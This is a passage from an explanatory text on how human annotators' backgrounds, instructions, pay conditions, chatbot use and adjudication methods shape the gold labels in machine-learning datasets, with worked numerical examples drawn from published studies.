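Labels of chatbot answers also depend on who gives them. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups to rate every conversation, then excluded 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered yes to any of them, the team counted that rater's overall verdict as "unsafe".

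An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of the 350 conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", while the reverse happened in 4 per cent. An answer key based on the crowd's majority votes would therefore record as safe about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

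The experts may have recognised dangers that most of the crowd missed. But the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been quicker to apply company policies that ordinary people do not associate with safety. The questions covered promotion of brands and celebrities as well as serious harm. As with the journalists who checked news stories, the comparison cannot show whose labels are better.

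Raters within the same demographic group also disagreed with each other. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino and Latina raters agreed most when agreement was measured by an inter-rater reliability coefficient, but white raters agreed most when it was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 members, so a few unusual people could easily affect these comparisons.

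### Group averages and individual annotators

Two groups of annotators can differ in their average labels without every member labelling like their group's average. Assuming otherwise is the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators, an average of 22 each, and trained a language model with a separate component for each annotator so that it could learn something about that person's labelling habits.

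They compared this with a version that had an extra component for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they built another version with the same components but shuffled the annotators between groups at random. For women's labels, the average accuracy score was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. Gender groups had no significant benefit for men's labels either, and nor did groups based on age, education or sexual orientation.

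But the model had already learned from each annotator's past labels, so demographics may have added little new information. A later study, *Beyond Demographics* by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), also tested predictions for people whose labels were not in the training data. The team trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on 147,297 labels from five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings. For annotators in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but adding an ID number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made a negligible difference.

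Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details mainly helped their model predict the labels of annotators who had a unique combination of those details. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as precisely as an ID number would. The model had mostly learned how particular people label, and very little about how groups do. The tests did not include political or moral beliefs, which were more strongly linked to annotators' labels in Sap's study.

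*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed more than 205,000 labels from four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language. Its statistical model gives each annotator and each text its own baseline, which separates differences between groups of annotators from the effects of unusually strict annotators and unusually shocking texts. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself.

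An earlier analysis had found group differences in one of those two datasets. Maurer's team suggests that these differences may have disappeared because its model accounts for how strict each annotator is. The dataset's 13,036 labels came from only 262 people. If several very strict people happen to belong to the same group, an analysis that doesn't adjust for individual strictness can mistake their habits for a group difference.

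Some characteristics did affect ratings in combination with the text. Hateful words raised offensiveness ratings more among older annotators than among younger ones. In another dataset, women appeared to rate posts with slurs about prostitution more harshly than men did. But when Maurer and colleagues randomly split that dataset's annotators into two equal groups, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. One apparent effect of religion was probably a coincidence, because Hindu annotators happened to receive more of the posts with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters.

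In the fourth dataset, annotators' attitudes towards the specific post predicted their toxicity ratings more consistently. They gave lower ratings to posts they were happy to see and higher ratings to posts they wanted removed. These attitudes are so close to the toxicity judgement itself that they do little to explain it, a weakness that the questionnaire on racist beliefs shares to a lesser degree.

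Political views can still matter when they are relevant to the label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared annotators' backgrounds with about 3,000 labelling assignments on posts about US elections. Most associations were small, but political ideology was moderately associated with whether annotators called a post speculation (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1).

A difference between groups can decide a majority vote even when it barely helps predict one person's label. Suppose that 55 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men would call a comment offensive. In a crowd with equal numbers of each, knowing a person's gender would raise the chance of predicting their label correctly from 50 to only 55 per cent. But a majority of 101 randomly chosen women would call the comment offensive about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 16 per cent for 101 randomly chosen men. Even with five voters,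 the figures would be 59 and 41 per cent.

Gold labels on closely divided items therefore depend on who is in the crowd, even if demographics explain little about individuals. Crowds are not balanced samples of the public. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that women make up more than 60 per cent of crowd workers in the United States, whereas most crowd workers in much of the rest of the world are men. Demographic records may also be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that some workers misreport where they live to qualify for better-paid tasks.

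### What annotators know about the writer

The same annotator may label a post differently after learning more about its writer. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. Tweets in African American English were more likely than others to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). A system trained on the first collection flagged 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in English more typical of white Americans.

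The correlations alone do not prove that the workers were biased. One collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets may not have been typical of each dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore tested whether judgements of the same tweets changed when workers were given different information about them.

They selected 1,351 tweets and asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the dialect that software had detected, and were told to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. Instructions encouraged a third group to consider the writer's likely race directly. The table gives the share of yes answers for tweets in African American English.

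| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Could be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 per cent. Since the tweets were the same, the extra information must have changed how workers answered. They may have realised that an expression they took for an insult was ordinary in the writer's dialect, which would remove an error they shared.

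But the workers, about three quarters of whom were white, may also have held back because they did not want to seem prejudiced, as Sap's team acknowledges. It is impossible to tell from the labels whether they understood the text better or were just being cautious. Still, people on social media often have some idea of who wrote a post, so an answer key based on the text alone may not reflect how real readers would take it.

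### Asking for opinions or enforcing rules

Requesters often give annotators a definition of what to label. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a definition makes annotators agree more. In the study, 56 people judged whether each of 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct before they began and again above every tweet, while the other 31 relied on their own understanding.

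Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across both groups and all three questions, and showing people Twitter's definition did not consistently raise it. Sang and Stanton present the 0.29 as a result of showing the definition, but it is only the highest value in that range. The definition did make people want to ban more of the tweets, 32.6 per cent compared with 17.6 per cent among those who did not see it. People who saw it also gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and banning 96 per cent of the time. This makes sense because the definition was a rule about what Twitter prohibited.

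Much more detailed instructions had a larger effect in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups and asked every annotator to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
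| Apply detailed written rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given only a short definition disagreed on much the same tweets as those who gave their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the annotators with the short definition tended to fall back on their own views. The detailed rules raised agreement because the person who wrote them had already decided many of the doubtful cases.

Suppose a rule defines a post as hateful only if it contains a slur or threatens violence. Twenty careful annotators will agree that "Women should not be allowed to vote" is not hateful, even if they all personally think it is. Their agreement shows that the rule is clear and that they followed it, but it is no evidence that the rule defines hate well. The labels record the judgement of whoever wrote the rule, however many annotators apply it.

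Such rules are still useful for some purposes. A company that wants software to apply its content policy needs labels that follow the policy, and disagreement is then a sign of a careless annotator or an unclear rule. A researcher studying public opinion needs people's own views, and disagreement is part of the result. Röttger's team recommends choosing one approach openly, because many datasets are too inconsistent to represent one policy and have too few annotators to represent a population.

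Written rules also let outsiders see and challenge the chosen view. However, they rarely cover every case, so annotators have to use their own judgement on the rest, and the finished labels usually do not show where this happened. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators generally do not record which guideline they applied, and proposes that they do so for each item.

### An informed minority of one

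Suppose a viewer comments on a video of a woman's engineering lecture, "Great talk. Who wrote it for you?" Three of four annotators read the comment as a harmless joke about speechwriters and label it "not sexist". The fourth, an engineer who has often heard people credit her work to male colleagues, labels it "sexist". By majority vote, the gold label is "not sexist".

Hiring more people from the same crowd is unlikely to change this. If one in four potential annotators would recognise the insult, "sexist" would get at least three of four votes only about 5 per cent of the time, and would almost never win a majority on a panel of a hundred. Dawid and Skene's method would probably count the engineer's dissent against her. The surprisingly popular rule might favour her answer, but it might equally favour the answer of someone who takes offence at every compliment and knows that most people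 do not.

Whether her vote should count for more depends on what the label is for. If it is meant to measure how the public would react, she is one member of the public, and the main fault of the vote is that it included only four people. If the label has to follow a platform's policy, the policy's wording matters more than her experience. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a case in which a dataset's developer may want annotators not to rely on their own experience.

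Her dissent should count as expertise if the question is whether the comment repeats a familiar insult, because how people use such remarks is partly a matter of fact, and she knows something about it that the other three do not. The project could show them her explanation, as in the VariErr study, and see whether they then recognise the insult.

The relevant expertise comes from her experience, and not every woman has it. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), annotators with stronger neosexist attitudes (roughly, resentment of efforts towards gender equality) labelled fewer items as sexist. A panel with equal numbers of men and women could therefore still overlook the insult. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Local people with community ties often interpreted the tweets differently from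 trained social work students, because they knew the language and the events being discussed.

Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label posts as hate speech, the opposite of the pattern in DICES. Outside knowledge can mislead annotators. Díaz's team cites evidence that medical experts more often read a relation between two medical terms into a sentence that does not state it, because they already know the relation exists. The engineer could make a similar mistake if the next comment really is a question about a speechwriter, so the project should also check her labels on harmless comments of that kind before giving them extra weight.

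## What workers report and what audits of published datasets find

Crowd workers have described conditions that give them a reason to choose the label they expect the majority to choose, and staff at labelling firms have said that they try to guess what the client wants. The engineer who recognised the insult in "Great talk. Who wrote it for you?" might therefore never have labelled it "sexist". If she expected the requester to reject labels that differed from the majority's, she would have had a better chance of being paid if she chose "not sexist". All four votes would then have agreed, and the dataset would not have shown that she recognised the insult.

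### Pay that depends on approval

Berg (2016), in *Income security in the on-demand economy*, surveyed 1,167 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Crowdflower for the International Labour Organization (ILO) in late 2015. Ninety-four per cent had at some point had work rejected or not been paid for it. Many admitted they had made mistakes, but 34 per cent said only a few of the rejections were justified, and 19 per cent said none were. Workers complained of vague instructions and requesters they could not reach. VoxEU describes a later ILO survey in which nearly nine in ten workers had lost pay through rejections.

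Berg's 94 per cent is a share of workers, not tasks, so it includes anyone with a single rejection in a long career. It also covers every kind of task, including transcription and surveys, so it doesn't measure how often workers lost pay for choosing a minority label.

Even a rare penalty can change how people answer if it is severe enough. If a requester admits only workers with an approval rate of at least 98 per cent, a newcomer who has submitted 100 tasks is shut out after three rejections, perhaps for tasks worth a few cents each. Kummerfeld (2021) estimated that workers do about 2.25 months of poorly paid work before better tasks open up to them. Klie and colleagues advise requesters to keep such thresholds low to avoid forcing people into that work.

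Crowd work was the main source of income for 37 per cent of Berg's respondents. Median hourly earnings were $4.65 for American workers on Mechanical Turk, $1.65 for Indian workers on the same platform, and 94 cents for Crowdflower workers. These figures count the unpaid time workers spent searching for tasks and taking tests, about 18 minutes for every hour of paid work.

Low pay doesn't necessarily make labels worse. Berg cites experiments by Mason and Watts in which higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better, although workers on an online forum disputed the result. The approval system is a more serious problem for a vote among annotators, because it rewards workers for giving the expected answer.

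Suppose 40 per cent of potential workers consider a comment abusive and 60 per cent do not, but the instructions suggest that the requester hopes to find abuse. If half of those who consider it harmless label it "abusive" to be safe, 70 per cent of workers will vote that way. The chance that a majority of five workers will vote "abusive" rises from 32 to 84 per cent, although no one's opinion has changed. Two workers picked at random will also agree 58 per cent of the time instead of 52, so the labels will look slightly more reliable.

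### Guessing what the client wants

The clearest evidence of such guessing comes from firms that label images. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two of these firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the firm to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, without saying which categories to use. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. "We try to guess what the client would value the most", a quality analyst told the researchers. To save time, the team gave each category to a single annotator. The analyst worried that this left no way to check the counts, but expected the client to refuse to pay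 for a second look.

When annotators were unsure of a label, they usually asked a superior instead of comparing answers with one another. A question could go from a reviewer to a team leader, then to the quality analyst and finally to the client. One reviewer recalled being certain that she understood some earlier instructions until the client rejected the work, and she then concluded that she had been wrong.

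The firm in Sofia held what its founder called alignment meetings. If annotators marked damage in car photographs inconsistently, a project manager called them into the office and worked with them until their labels matched. This is a reasonable way to train people for a technical task, but a high agreement score after such a meeting mostly shows that the annotators learned to match each other's labels.

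In another of the Sofia firm's projects, annotators sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity. The client's list of ethnicities was Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican, with no separate category for people from the Middle East, where the firm's annotators came from. The annotators still told Miceli's team that the work was easy, and the project manager remembered it as the only job nobody had asked questions about. A requester could easily take the lack of questions as a sign that the categories fitted the faces.

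Miceli and colleagues chose these firms partly because their clear hierarchies made it easier to trace who decided what, so deference may be more visible there than elsewhere. Because crowd workers have no team leader to ask, they know less about what the requester wants, but their pay depends more directly on guessing it. Deferring to the client can be right, for instance when an insurer wants software that applies its own damage scale. It does harm when the client wants to learn what is in the picture, or what people think of it, but gets labels that reflect its own expectations.

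### Testimony from 2025 and 2026

More recent testimony appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two organisations surveyed 160 people in the United States who label data or train and test AI systems, and interviewed 15 of them.

Of these workers, 36 per cent said that the requirements for staying in good standing were very unclear, and 50 per cent said they were somewhat unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. Among those who had to meet an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. One worker said they had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours. Another, with expertise in business, lost marks when a reviewer without that expertise disagreed with an answer.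 Managers advised this worker to raise their average mark by doing more tasks, since appeals took too much effort.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised Gemini answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Raters who follow the new policy may still judge honestly, but several raters without medical training could easily miss the same error in a medical answer.

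TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested the questions for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They told respondents in the introduction that the answers would inform policy ideas and support organisations "working to build worker power". People with grievances had more reason to respond than others, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. Most respondents were also employees of contracting firms such as Telus and GlobalLogic, with a median wage of $15 an hour. Only 19 per cent were independent contractors, the usual status of crowd workers.

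Krista Pawloski, a longtime Mechanical Turk worker, recalls in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, a 2026 article in the magazine In These Times, that requesters could refuse payment without repercussions. Pawloski helped lead Turkopticon, which began as a website for workers to rate requesters and had collected more than half a million reviews before the platform closed. Pawloski also appears in the union's report, so the two accounts are not entirely separate.

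These accounts are good evidence that workers have a motive to give the expected answer. They cannot show how many labels workers changed, or whether the changes made the labels less accurate, because a worker who guesses what the requester wants may well guess the truth. Researchers could find out by giving the same items to two randomly chosen groups, paying one group for any careful answer and the other only for matching the majority, and then checking both sets of labels against answers established another way.

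### Workers who ask a chatbot

Workers under time pressure can also get answers from a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers did so when paid a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The study collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 people.

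The researchers trained a classifier to detect machine-written text, using two sets of summaries of the same abstracts. Crowd workers had written one set for a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers generated the other with ChatGPT. The classifier identified 99 per cent of test summaries correctly. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries more likely than not to be machine-written, which produced the estimate of 46 per cent. The lower estimate counts only the 15 summaries it rated at least 98 per cent likely to be machine-written.

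The researchers also recorded workers' keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Five people had typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as machine-written. This supports the method, but the sample of 46 is very small, and the two estimates are compatible with any rate from 20 to 61 per cent once chance is allowed for.

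A larger study soon produced similar figures. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used a model. They then randomly assigned another 720 people to nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 28 per cent with no restrictions, and 16 per cent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image they could not copy. Workers did not reliably admit to using a model. Of 31 people whose speed or pasted text showed that they had, only 11 said so.

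Guntuku's later study of donated ChatGPT histories found AI assistance in only 1 per cent of submissions. Veselovsky's team found a higher rate, but they had chosen summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Guntuku counted many kinds of submissions, including ones where clicking an answer is quicker than asking ChatGPT. Workers who broke a requester's rules may also have been less willing to donate their histories. The rate for labelling tasks is therefore probably well below a third, though it could be higher for items that take a lot of reading.

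The machine-written summaries kept 40 per cent of the keywords for essential information, compared with 31 per cent for the human ones. They were also much more alike, scoring 46 per cent on a measure of similarity, compared with 27 per cent. That is an acceptable trade-off for someone who needs a single good summary, but it is a problem for voting, which relies on people making different mistakes.

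If five workers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority label is correct 84 per cent of the time. Suppose two of them instead paste in the same model's answer. If the model is wrong, the majority label is correct only when the other three workers are all right, which happens 34 per cent of the time. If the model is right, only one of the three needs to be right, which happens 97 per cent of the time. The pasted answers therefore make the majority labels more accurate overall if the model is right on more than about 78 per cent of items.

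But the key's remaining errors tend to be the model's errors. If a developer later scores that model against the key, the model gets credit for many of its own mistakes, and a better model loses marks for avoiding them. Reidsma and Carletta found the same kind of inflated score in simulation when a network learned its annotators' systematic errors, though here the errors would come from the model being tested.

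### What dataset papers leave out

Dataset users can usually learn about these conditions only from the paper that introduced the dataset. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues examined whether machine learning papers in social computing report where their human labels come from. Denton and colleagues cite that study as evidence that researchers pay little attention to who their annotators are and document little about them.

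Klie and colleagues' audit covers a wider range of text datasets. Of the 591 papers they read, 298 described people labelling or writing the data. Of these, 52 per cent reported some measure of agreement, and 60 per cent described the labelling scheme or published the instructions or interface. Only 18 per cent mentioned training the annotators, and many did not clearly explain how disagreements were settled.

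Even the agreement figures are often hard to interpret. About a third of them came from part of the dataset, and about half of those came from 200 items or fewer. No figure came with a margin of error. Some papers described values below 0.3 as reasonable, although researchers usually want at least 0.67.

Klie and colleagues rated the overall quality control as excellent in about 25 per cent of the papers, sufficient in 45 per cent and subpar in 30 per cent. The study's first author made all these ratings alone, in more than 100 hours of reading. The ratings could reflect only what the papers reported, so a careful team that wrote little about its methods would have received a poor one.

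An audit of papers can find that nobody checked the labels, but someone has to inspect the items to find out whether the labels are wrong. The teams behind 18 per cent of the papers did this and reported a median error rate of 6 per cent. Such estimates can be badly wrong. The makers of TACRED, a dataset for identifying relations between the people and organisations named in a sentence, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7 per cent had wrong labels. Other researchers later inspected all the items and put the figure at 23.9 per cent.

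Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, and recommend inspecting at least 500 items. Yet a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of only about three percentage points at that error rate, so chance alone can't explain the gap. More probably, the two groups of inspectors had different ideas of what counts as an error, or the first sample was not representative, and a larger sample would fix neither problem.

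### A critical review of 346 papers

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) judge the same practices much more harshly in *The Consensus Trap*. They argue that a single "ground truth" is an illusion, and that majority voting silences minorities while appearing to be neutral quality control.

Their review began with all 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to about 3,040, screening titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full papers left 346. Three researchers then grouped the papers by theme. Unlike Klie and colleagues, they did not count how many papers followed each practice, so the review shows which criticisms recur but not how common the practices are.

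The selection also favours certain kinds of research. A paper could match the keyword search with a technical term such as "label noise", or with "invisible work" or "epistemic justice", which concerns whose knowledge gets a fair hearing. The search was stricter for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, because many of its papers mention datasets only in passing. NeurIPS and ACL, the main conference on language technology, published 71 per cent of the original papers but only 16 per cent of the final 346. Most of the rest came from conferences on human-computer interaction and the ethics of AI. This suits a review of criticism, but themes that recur in these papers may be much less prominent among the people who build most datasets.

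The review supports the interviews on working conditions. Several of its papers describe workers who suppress their own view and guess what the requester wants because they fear not being paid. Munir and colleagues go further, calling consensus "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent". Their evidence for this is mainly workers' accounts, which can show that the pressure exists but not that it produces most agreement. People also agree on many items because the answer is obvious.

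The review is also inconsistent about accuracy. Munir and colleagues argue against a single truth, which is convincing for judgements of offence or safety, where Plank and others make the same case. But they also recommend hiring people with direct experience of a subject, and their best argument for this is a finding that such volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowd workers on specialised data. A claim about accuracy makes sense only if some answers are correct.

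They also identify a newer threat to independence. In a growing number of projects, a model generates a label and a person confirms or corrects it. Workers tend to accept a plausible label because disagreeing takes more effort. Five people who check the same label all start from one opinion, like the workers who pasted in a chatbot's answer, but here the requester supplies that opinion.

### Publishing every annotator's label

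The audits and critiques make similar recommendations. Denton and colleagues ask dataset makers to consider publishing each annotator's response alongside the final label, with summary statistics on the annotators' backgrounds. Klie and colleagues also want dataset makers to publish individual labels and a full account of who the annotators were and how the project settled disagreements. Miceli and colleagues would add a record of who had the power to decide what a label meant. Munir and colleagues suggest that annotators log their reasons for difficult decisions.

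With individual labels, other researchers can test an answer key by calculating a margin of error for the agreement figure, trying a different aggregation rule, or looking for patterns in the disagreements. Nie's team used the original five votes per pair to find SNLI's most closely divided pairs, then collected 100 new labels for each. The team could not have told those pairs from the unanimous ones using the gold labels alone.

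Publishing each annotator's background is riskier because, as Orlikowski's team found, a combination of age, gender, race and education can single out one annotator in a dataset. Denton and colleagues suggest publishing summary statistics, which protect workers better, but nobody can use them to check whether one group of annotators labelled differently from another.

Individual labels also record only what workers submitted. If the engineer chose "not sexist" to protect her pay, the published file would show four people in agreement. To get her real opinion, a requester has to promise, before the work starts, to pay for every careful answer, whatever its label.

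## Experiments on who settles disputes, and how

A requester who pays for every careful answer will get more honest labels, and probably more disagreement. An answer key still needs one gold label per item, so the requester has to drop the disputed items, collect more votes, ask a senior person to decide, or let the annotators discuss them. Each of these methods can reduce mistakes in the key, but it can also replace the annotators' biases with those of whoever makes the final decision.

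### Discarding, voting again or asking a senior

Suppose two annotators answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 490 questions and both wrong on 90, and they disagree on the other 420. The table shows the answer keys that result from different ways of handling those 420.

| Treatment of disputed questions | Questions in the key | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
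|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 580 | 490 (84.5%) | 90 |
| Ask a third annotator who is right 70% of the time | 1,000 | 784 (78.4%) | 216 |
| Ask an expert who is right 90% of the time | 1,000 | 868 (86.8%) | 132 |
| Ask an expert who is always right | 1,000 | 910 (91.0%) | 90 |

The third annotator decides each disputed question alone, so the label is only as reliable as one person's judgement. An expert does better, but even an infallible one leaves 90 wrong labels in the key, because the expert never sees questions on which both annotators made the same mistake. If the annotators adopt a shared reading on 30 per cent of items, as in the earlier model of shared errors, the number rises to 153.

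Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also makes the test easier. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of cancer doctors answer 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using the patients' medical records. The doctors agreed on 326 questions (65.2 per cent). A senior haematologist reviewed the other 174, after which the team kept 143 and excluded 31. The team excluded none of the 200 questions that a doctor could answer from a single record, but it excluded 21 of the 200 that required following a patient over time and 10 of the 100 that required applying clinical criteria to many documents.

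Another option is to collect extra votes only where needed. Sun, Kotek and colleagues (2020) tested this at Apple in *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution*, first by simulating the labelling of 10,000 items.

| Method | Accuracy | Labels collected |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 80.9% | 10,000 |
| Two workers, with an expert for disputes | 94.0% | 23,382 |
| Majority of five workers | 93.4% | 50,000 |
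| Majority of seven workers | 95.4% | 70,000 |
| Two workers, then more until a majority emerges (at most five) | 94.9% | 25,495 |

Adding workers one at a time was almost as accurate as collecting seven votes per item, used little more than a third as many labels, and needed no experts. However, Sun's team assumed that workers don't systematically confuse particular labels and that their wrong answers are spread evenly across the other labels. Under these assumptions, two workers who agree are very rarely wrong, so it is safe to stop as soon as two agree.

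The team then used the method on 60,000 requests to a commercial virtual assistant, which workers sorted into more than 60 types. Each request received between three and nine labels, and 5 per cent still had no majority label after nine. These disagreements clustered around a few easily confused types, a pattern the simulation had ruled out. Sun and colleagues attribute many of them to overlapping types and ambiguous requests. A user who says only "Chicago", for instance, might want the weather in the city or music by the band. If an expert picked one, the gold label would record little more than the expert's preference.

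Majority votes helped even less in *ROBE* (Verkijk and Vossen, 2026), a test built from the handwritten archives of the Dutch East India Company. At least four annotators marked words that refer to events, such as voyages, sales and attacks, in documents from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. A majority vote settled only 47 per cent of the cases that needed adjudication. In about half of those, the majority decided that the word did not refer to an event, so voting chose an event type in only about 23 per cent of all the cases needing adjudication. For the cases that voting did not settle, the researchers consulted the annotation guidelines and historians. The project's formal scheme of event types was enough to settle only 12 per cent of these.

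Verkijk and Vossen later asked participants in two workshops for historians to judge labels as "useful" or "misleading". Participants called the adjudicated labels useful 68 per cent of the time in the first workshop and 84 per cent in the second. They called the predictions of a simple version of the researchers' model useful 75 and 79 per cent of the time. But only 38 per cent of the events that model marked counted as correct when the researchers scored it strictly against the adjudicated labels. Many participants had little experience of reading archives, and a label can be useful without being exactly right. Still, the gap between the usefulness ratings and the strict score suggests that the adjudicated label was often one of several acceptable readings.

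Some projects mix these methods. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used several to check the questions in a safety test for AI tutors. Pairs of undergraduates discussed their disagreements in one stage, and in another three Prolific workers voted and the majority decided. A senior researcher settled conflicts between the stages. The final labels alone don't show whether a discussion, a vote or one researcher decided a particular item.

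### Errors that never reach the adjudicator

An adjudicator who sees only disputed items cannot correct a mistake that all the annotators made. This does the most damage when annotators have to notice something easy to overlook. Suppose 100 passages in a set of chatbot answers each contain a factual error, and two annotators each independently notice 20 per cent of the errors and raise no false alarms. Both flag 4 of the faulty passages, exactly one of them flags each of another 32, and neither flags the remaining 64. Even if the adjudicator correctly confirms all 32 disputed errors, the key will list 36 errors and record 64 faulty passages as correct.

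A better adjudicator would not help with those 64. The project would have to send the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed items or find another source of disagreement, such as a third annotator or an AI system.

Moll's team found some of these hidden errors while testing an AI system against the team's finished answer key. The system's answers differed from the key on 115 of the 469 questions. The senior haematologist examined all 115 and concluded that the system was right and the key wrong on 11, or 2.3 per cent of all the questions. Two doctors had answered every question, and a third had reviewed their disagreements. The key may contain more errors, because nobody re-examined the answers on which it matched the system.

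This haematologist had also settled the original disputes, so some of the 115 verdicts were on the haematologist's own earlier decisions. Another doctor classified 46 of the cases without seeing those verdicts and mostly agreed with them (a kappa of 0.67), but that doctor had been one of the four original annotators. A study of eye screening in Thailand, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), separated these roles more. Two specialists graded each image independently and, if they disagreed, graded it again, up to three times in all. If they still disagreed, a separate senior specialist decided. Repeated grading gives people a chance to correct their own slips before anyone overrules them, but when both specialists made the same mistake, the image was neither regraded nor sent to the senior specialist.

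An adjudicator who helped label the items has a stake in the outcome. Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora*, studied phrases that readers can understand only through something mentioned earlier, such as "the door" after a mention of a house. One of the two authors searched 26 texts for such phrases, and eight graduate students divided the same texts among themselves. The author and the students both found 133 phrases, the author alone found another 257, and the students alone found another 172.

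On review, Levine and Zeldes accepted 64 of the 172 phrases that only the students had marked, or 37 per cent. The final key contained 401 phrases. If it included all 133 that both sides had found and nothing new, they must have kept about 204 of the 257 that only the author had marked, or 79 per cent. The author had helped to define the task and may have been better at it. Helping to define it could also have made the author's readings look more natural during the review. A reviewer from outside the project who didn't know who had marked each phrase could have helped to separate these explanations.

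### Medical answers reviewed by doctors and fact-checkers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) used a model judge to find errors that a consensus of human annotators had missed. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, having instructed the chatbot to insert an error in 140 of them. They split each answer into sections at the line breaks.

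The first-pass annotators were 20 employees and collaborators of the project, including AI researchers, students training for medical careers and medical professionals. At least two of them checked each of 1,741 sections that made a factual claim. They disagreed on 402 of these sections and unanimously reported an error in only six. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.15.

Cecil and Freedman then asked GPT-5 to look for factual errors. It flagged 389 sections in which no annotator had reported one. They added these to the 402 disputed sections, along with 35 in which everyone had missed an inserted error and eight in which only the annotators had found one, for a total of 834 sections.

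Two groups of adjudicators, hired through Prolific, each reviewed all 834 sections. The medical experts were 21 general practitioners, who earned $130 an hour and relied on what they already knew. The fact-checkers were 156 people who had passed Prolific's fact-checking tests. They earned $30 an hour and had to look for published evidence. The experts found errors in 692 sections and cleared 120, while the fact-checkers found errors in 596 and cleared 172. Two adjudicators from the same group disagreed on the rest.

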